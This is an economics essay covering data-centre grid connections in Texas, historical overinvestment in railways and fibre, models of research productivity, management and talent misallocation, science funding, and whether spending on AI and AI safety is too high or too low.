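Data centres, which run AI and other online services, have recently created the opposite problem, because private investors want to build them faster than the grid can connect them. By August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the grid's record peak according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

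On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and stopped further approvals until it was complete. The law firm Bracewell (2026) expected the audit to take months. The order did not ban construction or automatically affect existing sites (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, calls it a striking reversal by a governor up for re-election in November. Polls showed that many residents opposed data centres near their homes, partly because of electricity costs.

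The 474 gigawatts of requests are a poor measure of the shortage. When a place in the queue costs little compared with what it might be worth, developers have reason to apply for several sites and build on one. Techstrong IT reports that speculative proposals had inflated the requests, and that some experts thought an audit to remove those proposals could help serious developers. But even if four-fifths of the 474 gigawatts came to nothing, the rest would exceed the highest demand the grid had ever met.

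It's hard to decide who should pay for the new lines. If the first developer pays for all of them, later ones may benefit without contributing. If all customers pay, households bear the loss when a data centre never opens. Large deposits would address both problems, because only developers who expected to build would pay them. Texas had already begun to tighten its rules. A law of June 2025 required users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose more about their plans and accept cuts in supply under some conditions (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

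Texas has built transmission lines ahead of demand before. In 2008 its regulators approved about 3,600 miles of lines to windy areas that had few wind farms, and utilities finished them within six years. The lines cost nearly $7 billion, about 40 per cent more than first estimated, and customers across the grid shared the cost. Slow grid expansion therefore isn't inevitable, though it is much easier to predict where the wind will blow than where data centres will open.

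### Railways and fibre

Markets can also build too much. During the British railway boom of the 1840s, Parliament authorised thousands of miles of new line. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the authorised miles. Many of the lines they did build duplicated one another. Mark Casson later designed a hypothetical network with 13,000 miles of track that would have served Britain about as well as the 20,000 miles that existed in 1914.

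Business stealing explains part of this. A second line between two towns can be profitable if it takes half the passengers from the first, even if those passengers gain little. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that too many firms may enter a market when each new firm must pay a large fixed cost and takes customers from its rivals. The fixed costs that make a bridge hard to finance can therefore also lead to duplication when investors are optimistic.

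American telecommunications companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months. It was doubling about once a year. By some estimates, they were using less than 5 per cent of the cable's capacity in 2001, and several of the largest companies soon went bankrupt. Other firms bought the cables cheaply and used them as traffic grew.

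The cables may have been laid too early even though they were eventually used. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on cable that nobody needs for eight years. At a cost of capital of 8 per cent, it could have set aside $540 million instead and had the full $1 billion when the demand arrived. Building early therefore wasted $460 million, even if every cable was later full. The waste was smaller than the investors' losses, because much of what they lost went to customers as lower prices.

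Shareholders and lenders bore most of the losses on railways and fibre. If Texas built power lines for every data centre in its queue and most of those centres never opened, households would pay much of the bill.

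## Measuring how well an economy improves its own methods

A drug company can make more of a drug by building a second factory. It gets better at producing the drug if its chemists find a process that yields more of it from the same materials. It gets better at improving its production methods if it buys a machine that lets those chemists test a thousand processes a week instead of ten.

Most of an economy's effort goes into ordinary production. In the United States, research takes less than 3 per cent of national income. Nobody separately measures how much effort goes into making research more effective, partly because a computer that simulates molecules can also be used for ordinary work such as payroll.

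A better process helps every factory that copies it, while building a second factory adds only a fixed amount of output until it wears out. A faster testing machine also speeds up later discoveries, perhaps including even faster machines. Whether such gains can build on themselves without limit depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### The Jones model of research

Economists usually study this question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) In the model,

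new ideas per year = *c* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*E* is research effort, *A* is the stock of ideas (measured by the productivity it makes possible), and *c* is a constant. This is the model used earlier to estimate the return on the next dollar of research, with *λ* in place of *σ* and 1 − *β* in place of *θ*.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling effort produces only 68 per cent more ideas. The other exponent, 1 − *β* (beta), is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the existing stock of ideas. It reflects both the tools past discoveries provide and the easy problems they use up.

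Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth rate = *c* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If 1 − *β* is below one and effort stays constant, growth slows as ideas accumulate, even when past discoveries help a good deal. With 1 − *β* at 0.8, a stock of ideas that is 10 per cent larger yields only about 8 per cent more new ideas each year, so the stock grows by a smaller percentage than before. Constant effort produces constant growth if 1 − *β* is exactly one, and accelerating growth if it is above one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI and calls the last case a self-sustaining acceleration. It reports that 1 − *β* has been well below one in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

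Below that threshold, effort has to rise by *β*/*λ* per cent for every 1 per cent of growth. A country can keep raising effort for a long time by moving more of its people into research, but eventually its research workforce can grow no faster than its population. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) roughly estimated how much of American growth since the 1950s came from sources that will run out. Income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year. Of this, 0.7 percentage points came from a rising share of people in research, 0.5 from more schooling, 0.3 from putting people and capital to better use, and 0.2 from a larger share of the population having jobs. The remaining 0.3 points came from population growth, the only source that could continue indefinitely.

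Suppose a country triples its research effort overnight and *λ* is 0.75. New ideas then arrive about 2.3 times as fast (3^0.75). Suppose also that *β* is 3, close to estimates for the American economy, and that before the jump productivity was growing by 1 per cent a year while effort rose by 4 per cent a year. The table shows what happens to growth if effort keeps rising by 4 per cent a year after the jump, and if it stays at its new level.

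| Years after effort triples | Growth if effort keeps rising | Growth if effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Even if effort keeps rising, half the extra growth is gone after about 12 years. But the country stays richer than it would otherwise have been, with productivity 10 per cent higher after ten years and eventually 32 per cent higher (3^(0.75/3) ≈ 1.32).

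A better research method works the same way, by raising *c*. A reform that let every researcher find 2.3 times as many ideas would put the country on the same path without tripling the payroll. Growth would be permanently faster only if similar reforms kept coming.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested whether *β* is above zero. The paper defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. To measure effort, it divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

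The best-known case that Bloom and his co-authors studied is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of around 35 per cent a year. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort had risen 18-fold while growth stayed about the same, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8 per cent a year.

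They found similar declines almost everywhere else. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the listed companies they studied. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. However, cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, as had cotton research on one of their two measures. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. The blog Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States.

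Chips have the lowest *β* of any case, at about 0.2, but their research productivity fell faster than the economy's because chip density doubled more than twenty times. If *λ* is 1, each doubling of chip density requires only 15 per cent more effort to keep up the pace, whereas for the whole economy, with *β* at 3, each doubling of productivity requires eight times the effort. Bloom and his co-authors think that chipmakers kept spending more because demand for better chips was growing so quickly. A fall in research productivity is not in itself a sign of waste, because even a perfectly run industry would solve its easier problems first and go on to harder ones for as long as the results were worth the cost.

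Researchers can also get better at research while research productivity falls. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over most of history. In the Jones model, *β* combines both effects, since tools from past discoveries make it smaller. But the speed-up doesn't prove that methods improved faster than problems got harder, because the number of people looking for ideas was also rising.

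### Whether ideas are really the problem

Bloom and his co-authors counted an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If plant breeders add two bushels an acre to the corn yield every year, the yield grows by 4 per cent when it is 50 bushels and by 1.3 per cent when it is 150. The breeders add as many bushels as before, but their measured productivity has fallen by two-thirds. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledged this and suggested that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. That is still the right question for judging whether growth can compound.

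Measuring effort is harder. When Bloom and his co-authors used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research was relevant to chips, and counted only that part, research productivity fell 8-fold instead of 18-fold. When they counted only Intel, it fell 347-fold, because Intel was new in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. Productivity fell by every measure, but it is unclear by how much.

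Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that the exponents are hard to estimate for similar reasons. Light has become much cheaper, for example, but nobody knows how to add up the research on generators, bulbs and diodes that contributed. In many cases, no available measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. They also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which suggests that *β* is much smaller than 3.

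For the whole economy, Bloom and his co-authors measured ideas by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Total factor productivity also rises when resources move to better firms and falls when they move to worse ones. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites a critique by Alexey Guzey, who argued that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation.

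The most serious challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which counted inventions directly by linking patents to American firms over 45 years. It found that firms now get more patents from a given amount of research, and that growth in a firm's patents is associated with growth in its output per worker about as strongly as before. Only the growth that patents didn't explain had declined. The magazine Asterisk reported from an earlier version of the study that patents per research dollar had risen by about 50 per cent since 1977, though the increase was statistically uncertain. It also reported that breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

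Patents are an imperfect measure too. Changes in the law can make them easier to get or more worth applying for, and American courts allowed patents on much more software during this period. Jerry Coughter, summarising the study, says that manufacturers now produce a smaller share of breakthrough patents, and information technology and professional services a larger one. Some of the increase may therefore reflect changes in what people patent rather than in how much they discover. The breakthrough measure is less affected by this problem, because a large number of trivial patents would not by itself produce texts that later inventors build on.

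If Fort and her co-authors are right, the economy has become worse at using inventions. Asterisk cites a study of American firms in which less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones, and another that attributes the problem mostly to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders. It is not clear why this happened. Slow adoption fits the case of chips worst, since chipmakers had no trouble selling denser chips and still needed 18 times the effort. For crops, or the economy as a whole, it could explain part of the apparent decline in research productivity. If so, the economy is missing improvements it could make by using existing inventions, whereas nobody would be at fault if new discoveries had simply become harder to make.

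### Weaving mills and football makers

The best evidence that firms leave profitable improvements undone comes from cotton mills near Mumbai. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues reported an experiment with 17 family-owned firms. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at all 20 plants. They then spent four months at 14 of them, chosen at random, helping managers introduce 38 standard practices, such as maintaining looms regularly, recording defects and tracking yarn. The other 6 received only the diagnosis.

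The 14 plants that received the consulting raised the share of practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points at the other plants. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, because they wasted less cloth and yarn and their looms ran more of the time. The researchers estimated the extra profit at about $300,000 a year for each plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market prices, so it would have paid for itself in ten months. Within three years the treated firms had opened more plants than the others. Twenty plants is a small sample, and the researchers calculated the profits from changes in defects, stocks and output instead of taking them from the firms' accounts. But even with half the estimated gain, the consulting would be a much better investment than most firms find.

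Ignorance was the main obstacle. Many owners had never heard of some of the practices, and doubted that others they knew about, such as recording defects, would be profitable, often because they thought their quality was already as good as their neighbours'. Competition didn't force them to find out, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and well-run firms grew slowly. Growth was slow because owners trusted only relatives to manage a plant. The number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

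The researchers went back about nine years after the experiment began. The plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the owners had no time to maintain them, but they were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms. Such gains compound far less than ideas in the Jones model, which everyone can use forever, because they reach few competitors and fade when a manager leaves.

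Pay incentives kept football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, from adopting a cutting tool that wasted less artificial leather. David Atkin and colleagues designed the tool and gave it to a random group of firms, but after 15 months hardly any used it regularly. Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, so learning to use the tool would have slowed the cutters and lowered their pay, while the owner would have kept the savings on leather. Cutters apparently told owners that the tool did not work well. The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer at some of the firms a bonus of about a month's wages for showing that they could use it, and more of those firms adopted it. The owners could easily have afforded the bonus, but they may not have realised that pay was the problem.

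### Talent in the wrong jobs

An economy can also improve its methods by giving the work to the people best at it. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary. Jones (2023) notes in slides for a talk on growth that white men made up 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 per cent in 2010.

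Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated how much this change contributed to growth. They assumed that women and Black men are born with the same range of talents as white men. On that assumption, a profession made up almost entirely of white men must exclude people who would be better at the job than some of those in it. From data on each group's jobs and pay, they inferred how high the barriers were and how far they fell. On their estimate, better use of talent produced about 20 per cent of the growth in output per worker over those fifty years, or 0.3 percentage points a year, and about 40 per cent of the growth in output per person, which also counts the effect of more women taking paid work. These figures would be too high if women and Black men chose different jobs in 2010 partly because they wanted different things from work.

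Any law firm could have profited from O'Connor's rejection by hiring an excellent lawyer at a low salary. Firms could find out her class rank, so ignorance of her ability can't explain why none did. Partners may have been willing to give up profit to avoid working with a woman, or feared that clients would leave. A single firm could do little about its clients' prejudice, or about girls whose families had never considered law school for them. Civil rights laws helped because they applied to every employer at once, so a firm that hired fairly no longer stood out.

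The gain from removing such barriers is large but limited, because it ends once everyone is in the right job. Better use of talent can still speed up research for decades if it brings in able people who would otherwise have done other work. Jones expects more talent to come from India and China, where poverty kept many potential researchers out of science.

### How funders choose research

Weaving firms could copy methods that had worked elsewhere for decades, but science funders often have no proven alternative to copy because they have tested so few of their own methods.

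Most funders rely on peer review, in which other scientists score each proposal. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, assigned at random from a pool of 150. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The random assignment rules out the possibility that harsh reviewers happened to get the novel ones. But novel projects may fail more often, so the low scores could be partly deserved.

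Reviewers' scores do contain useful information. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with better scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even among applicants with similar records. A funder that replaced peer review with a lottery would lose this information. A funder might still save time by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers can't rank. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of grant since 2013, choosing among proposals that pass a basic check, but it is unclear whether this leads to better science.

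Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian scientists spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals for one medical funder in 2012, or about 34 days for each. About one in five succeeded, so scientists spent around 170 days on proposals for each grant awarded. Some of that time went into planning they would have had to do anyway.

Other reforms would change what funders reward. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long, flexible funding and tolerates early failure, with equally accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. Because the funding was not assigned at random, the difference may reflect the institute's skill at spotting people who are about to do well. A funder could test the effect of flexible terms by offering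 them to a random half of its qualified applicants, but the results would take years.

Officials also have little incentive to try. Critics can point to funded projects that failed, but not to the discoveries that rejected projects would have made. And a funder that ran a useful trial would share the benefit with every other funder. Companies do too little basic research for the same reason.

Even modest reforms could be valuable. If *β* is 3, better methods that made all research 10 per cent more productive would eventually raise national productivity by about 3 per cent. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is around $900 billion a year, though the full gain would take decades. Reforms to public grants alone would achieve less, because companies do most of the research.

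### When waiting makes sense

In all these cases people left a likely improvement unused, but a firm that is slow to adopt a better method is not always making a mistake. American factories took decades to switch from steam to electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and only a little over half by 1919. The largest gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work, which usually required a new building.

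Suppose an old factory costs $80 to run for each tonne it produces. A new electric one would cost $90 a tonne, with $60 for running it and $30 for the building and machines. The owner should keep the old factory going, because its building is already paid for. A newcomer with an electric factory couldn't undercut it and still recover its costs. When the old factory wears out, replacing it with another of the same kind would cost $110 a tonne in all, so the owner should then switch to electricity. A planner who owned every factory in the country would also wait until the old ones wore out before switching.

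The weaving practices don't fit this explanation, since they needed little new equipment and paid for themselves within a year. Yet only 17 of the 66 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, although the consulting was free. Taking part required a lot of the owners' time, and an owner who deals with breakdowns every day may have little to spare. Some of the firms that refused may also have had less to gain, so we can't assume that every mill in the district would have improved by 17 per cent.

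## Judging what markets spend on AI and on its safety

The cotton mills near Mumbai passed up cheap, proven improvements. America's largest technology companies are taking the opposite risk by spending almost all the cash their businesses generate on data centres, mostly for AI, without knowing how profitable these will be.

### The size of the build-out

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled that total from the companies' results. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and more in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter, for example, was outside its cloud computing business.

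AI developers rent much of this capacity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied to sell shares to the public, so it had to publish its accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the high price of computing power rented at short notice. It has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on computing.

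OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published no such accounts, so its figures are less certain. The Information reported that OpenAI's cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash it takes in, would be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It had earlier expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, after $8 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). In July it showed investors a plan to spend $856 billion on computing, up from about $600 billion in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* gives the projected cash burn from 2026 to 2030 as $278 billion, which is out of date if it assumed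 the earlier $25 billion estimate for 2026.

The midpoint of the four large companies' plans, $730 billion, is about 2.3 per cent of American output of roughly $32 trillion. That total includes some data centres abroad and excludes other companies' spending. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment inside the United States at 1.9 per cent of output in 2026, according to Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* (2026). All American research, public and private, amounts to about 3 per cent of output.

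The share could rise a good deal. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That is about $1.29 trillion a year, or 3.6 per cent of average annual output of around $35.5 trillion. Relative to the economy, it would be a larger investment boom than those in canals, railways, electrification or motorways. The estimate is a projection from planned projects, many of which developers may cancel.

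### A weak test of patience

This boom could not have happened if stock markets never let companies give up cash today for uncertain profits later. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report. Shareholders have begun to object. The four companies together lost nearly $900 billion of market value after announcing their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The companies had announced their plans before the fall, so we don't yet know whether it will change those plans.

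However, the payoffs are fairly near. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's technical investment in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. That is close to the average planning horizon of 4.45 years that Dessaint and his co-authors found in company filings. So the boom shows that investors will fund a large gamble that should be decided within several years, but it is little evidence of whether they would fund a cancer drug that needs a 14-year trial.

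Theories of short-termism also predict that firms will protect investments like data centres. In Stein's model, managers cut spending that investors can't see, but investors can easily see a $200 billion building programme. Accounting rules help too, because they spread the cost of servers over several years, as they do for factories, while most research spending is deducted from profit immediately. And the founders of Meta and Alphabet have special shares that let them outvote all other shareholders, so they have less to fear from impatient investors than most managers do.

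None of this shows that the spending is efficient. Investors were also willing to wait for profits from railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cable in the 1990s.

### The case that companies spend too little

When AI models improve, customers get much of the benefit. Anthropic reported in its filing that lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Rivals also benefit, because they learn which methods work.

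One rough measure of how fast advances spread is how long the best open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, says that open models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Suppose an advance is worth $10 billion a year to users for five years, but its developer is ahead for only six months. If the developer can charge for half the value during that time and competition then drives the price down to cost, it collects $2.5 billion of the $50 billion, or 5 per cent.

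The lag is an imperfect measure of copying, because a rival may have made the same discovery independently and open models may do better on tests than in everyday use. A short lag also doesn't prove that developers invest too little, just as Nordhaus's low figure didn't prove that innovators in general do.

Hardware is harder to copy than ideas. In *Capital and industry*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter points out that other developers quickly adopted the technique of training models to reason at length before they answer. But they estimate that even a competitor with a government's budget would need one to two years to turn its money into working computing power. A developer therefore has more reason to invest in data centres, which it can keep to itself, than in ideas that others will soon use. Total spending on AI could be high even if too little of it goes to the most widely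 useful research.

Epoch AI's model of the economy, *GATE* (2025), suggests that even total spending on AI is too low. In the model, investment buys "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software running on it. More effective compute lets AI perform more of the tasks that people now do. This raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested. Under the model's standard assumptions, the best level of investment is far above what companies spend.

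If AI eventually raised American output by 10 per cent, it would add about $3.2 trillion a year at today's prices. Getting that gain one year sooner would be worth more than four times what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. But if the chance of such a gain is only one in ten, a year's head start is worth $320 billion, less than half of what they plan to spend. A planner who knows that more computing power will automate most work should invest enormous sums. Real investors don't know this, so judging them against that planner repeats the fault that Demsetz found in Arrow's comparison.

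In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) treat AI spending as a bet on a rare productivity boom. They choose the size of the boom so that investment in their model matches what companies are actually investing. The result shows what investors would need to believe for their spending to make sense, but not whether those beliefs are right.

### The case that companies spend too much

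In a hypothetical contest, four equal companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion in profit, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on hardware. A company keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. That happens when each has spent $187.5 billion, or $750 billion in all. If all four halved their spending, each would still have a one-in-four chance and would save about $94 billion. But no company will halve its spending alone, because its chance of winning would fall to one in seven. Companies in a patent race have the same incentive to keep spending on laboratories.

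*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), applies a more detailed version of this argument to AI. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The figure rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, presumably because extra capacity then attracts fewer new customers and takes more from rivals. On the lower estimate, about $243 billion of the $730 billion planned for 2026 would be excess. The BIS has also warned that continued competition could push the total payoff below the cost of the investment, according to American Banker's *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*.

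The estimate in *The AI investment race* depends on a few companies winning most of the market. This outcome is less plausible if open models catch up within months, because a company that gets ahead would not keep its customers for long. Fast copying therefore weakens this argument that markets invest too much, even though it supports the argument that they invest too little. Both arguments can hold if ideas spread quickly but only a few companies still have the capacity to run models at scale.

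Companies also duplicate work when they train similar models in secret. Some of this duplication is useful, as in a patent race, and competition keeps prices low. But each extra model of nearly the same quality adds less value than the one before, while its developer pays the full cost of training it.

Data centre hardware loses much of its value if demand takes years to catch up. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion, of which roughly two-thirds is computing equipment. That equipment loses about $4.6 billion of value a year if it lasts six years, or $6.8 billion a year if better chips make it obsolete after four. After the fibre boom, new owners could use the cables for decades, but chips that sit idle for four years will have lost most of their value by the time anyone needs them.

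Losses could also spread beyond shareholders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh warns that much of the borrowing is done through separate companies set up for single projects, so outsiders can't easily see who would bear the losses. In the BIS working paper, a bust forces indebted firms to sell specialised hardware all at once, when few others want it.

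The evidence does not settle whether total spending is too high or too low. The BIS working paper includes a cost that GATE's planner would avoid, while GATE allows for AI transforming the whole economy. Both results depend mainly on AI's eventual value, which nobody has measured.

### Safety that nobody can sell

Some safety work pays for itself. A developer whose model deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has good reason to prevent that. But if a developer finds a way to stop advanced AI from helping someone build a biological weapon, everyone is safer, including people who never buy its products. Preventing such catastrophes is a public good, so we should expect private companies to do too little of it.

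In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much spending would be enough. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Jones had two dangers in mind: someone might use AI to create a weapon that kills everyone, such as an engineered virus, or a superintelligent AI might itself wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice.

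Jones starts with the value that American policymakers place on preventing a death, around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, removing it could justify spending about 5 per cent of output every year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. People did not choose all of that loss, so it is only a rough guide to what they would pay.

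The first row of the table repeats this calculation for a population of 340 million, without discounting. The other rows change the size of the risk and the share of it that the spending removes.

| Risk of death over 20 years | Share of the risk removed | Most worth spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | $1.7 trillion |
| 1% | Half | $850 billion |
| 0.1% | Half | $85 billion |
| 0.1% | One-hundredth | $1.7 billion |

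These figures are upper limits. If $50 billion a year could halve the risk and no further spending would help, the right amount would be $50 billion, even if people were willing to pay more. Jones therefore built a model in which spending reduces risk and each extra dollar comes out of consumption. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations.

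The best amount to spend on AI safety varies widely with the assumptions. Klement on Investing's *Preventing the terminator scenario* reports that in one version of the model, it is about four times what the United States spends on defence. Assuming half as much risk lowers the amount to 8.3 per cent of output. If spending can remove only 20 per cent of the risk instead of half, the amount is 5.9 per cent, and if future generations count too, it is 29.5 per cent. Jones does not claim to know the exact number, and Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, noted "huge uncertainty" about the inputs to an early version.

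Nobody publishes a reliable total for actual spending on AI safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and spending has grown since. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts 1 per cent of American output at $290 billion and claims that safety needs more than 1,000 times its current funding. If $290 billion is the amount needed, current spending would be below $290 million. That figure probably omits much of what developers spend on their own safety staff and computing, which is hard to separate from ordinary product work. But even if the true figure were $3 billion, it would be about a hundredth of what Jones's model supports in most cases.

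This gap looks wider than the others so far, but it is also the least certain. Economists know roughly what past research has returned, but for AI safety they have to guess both the size of the risk and how much a dollar reduces it. As with other research, part of a sudden increase in funding would also just raise pay. But on Jones's values, an extra $1 billion a year for 20 years would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by only about 6 in a million.

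In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The argument for this spending therefore doesn't depend on caring about the distant future, although people often assume it does. They think governments should rely on cost-benefit analysis, because arguments from the value of all future people would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept.

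### Why each developer may go too fast

Slowing down, like spending more on safety, is a way to reduce the risk. Suppose two AI developers are each worth $1 trillion. By rushing, either can take $100 billion of value from the other, but rushing also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. The extra risk costs the developer that rushes 1 per cent of its own value, or $10 billion, which is far less than it gains. If both rush, neither gains on the other and each bears an extra risk worth about $20 billion, so both would prefer that neither rushed. Neither developer's calculation includes the cost to the American public, which is $34 trillion for each extra percentage point of risk on Jones's values.

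A policy change at Anthropic fits this pattern. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that paused while its rivals carried on would lose its position and might not make the world much safer.

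In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

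We would expect these statements from companies caught in a race that they would like to slow together, but also from leading companies that would benefit if smaller rivals had to slow down. A company's willingness to admit outside evaluators could help us tell which motive it has, because a company that only wanted to hold others back would have little reason to open its own laboratories first.

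An agreement to slow down is easier to reach when there are few competitors. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as a contest in which every team pays its costs whether or not it wins. They found that only the most competitive teams would take part, and expected the number of teams to stay small. But competitors can copy one another quickly, so if today's leaders slowed down, others would soon catch up. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law unless a government approved it.

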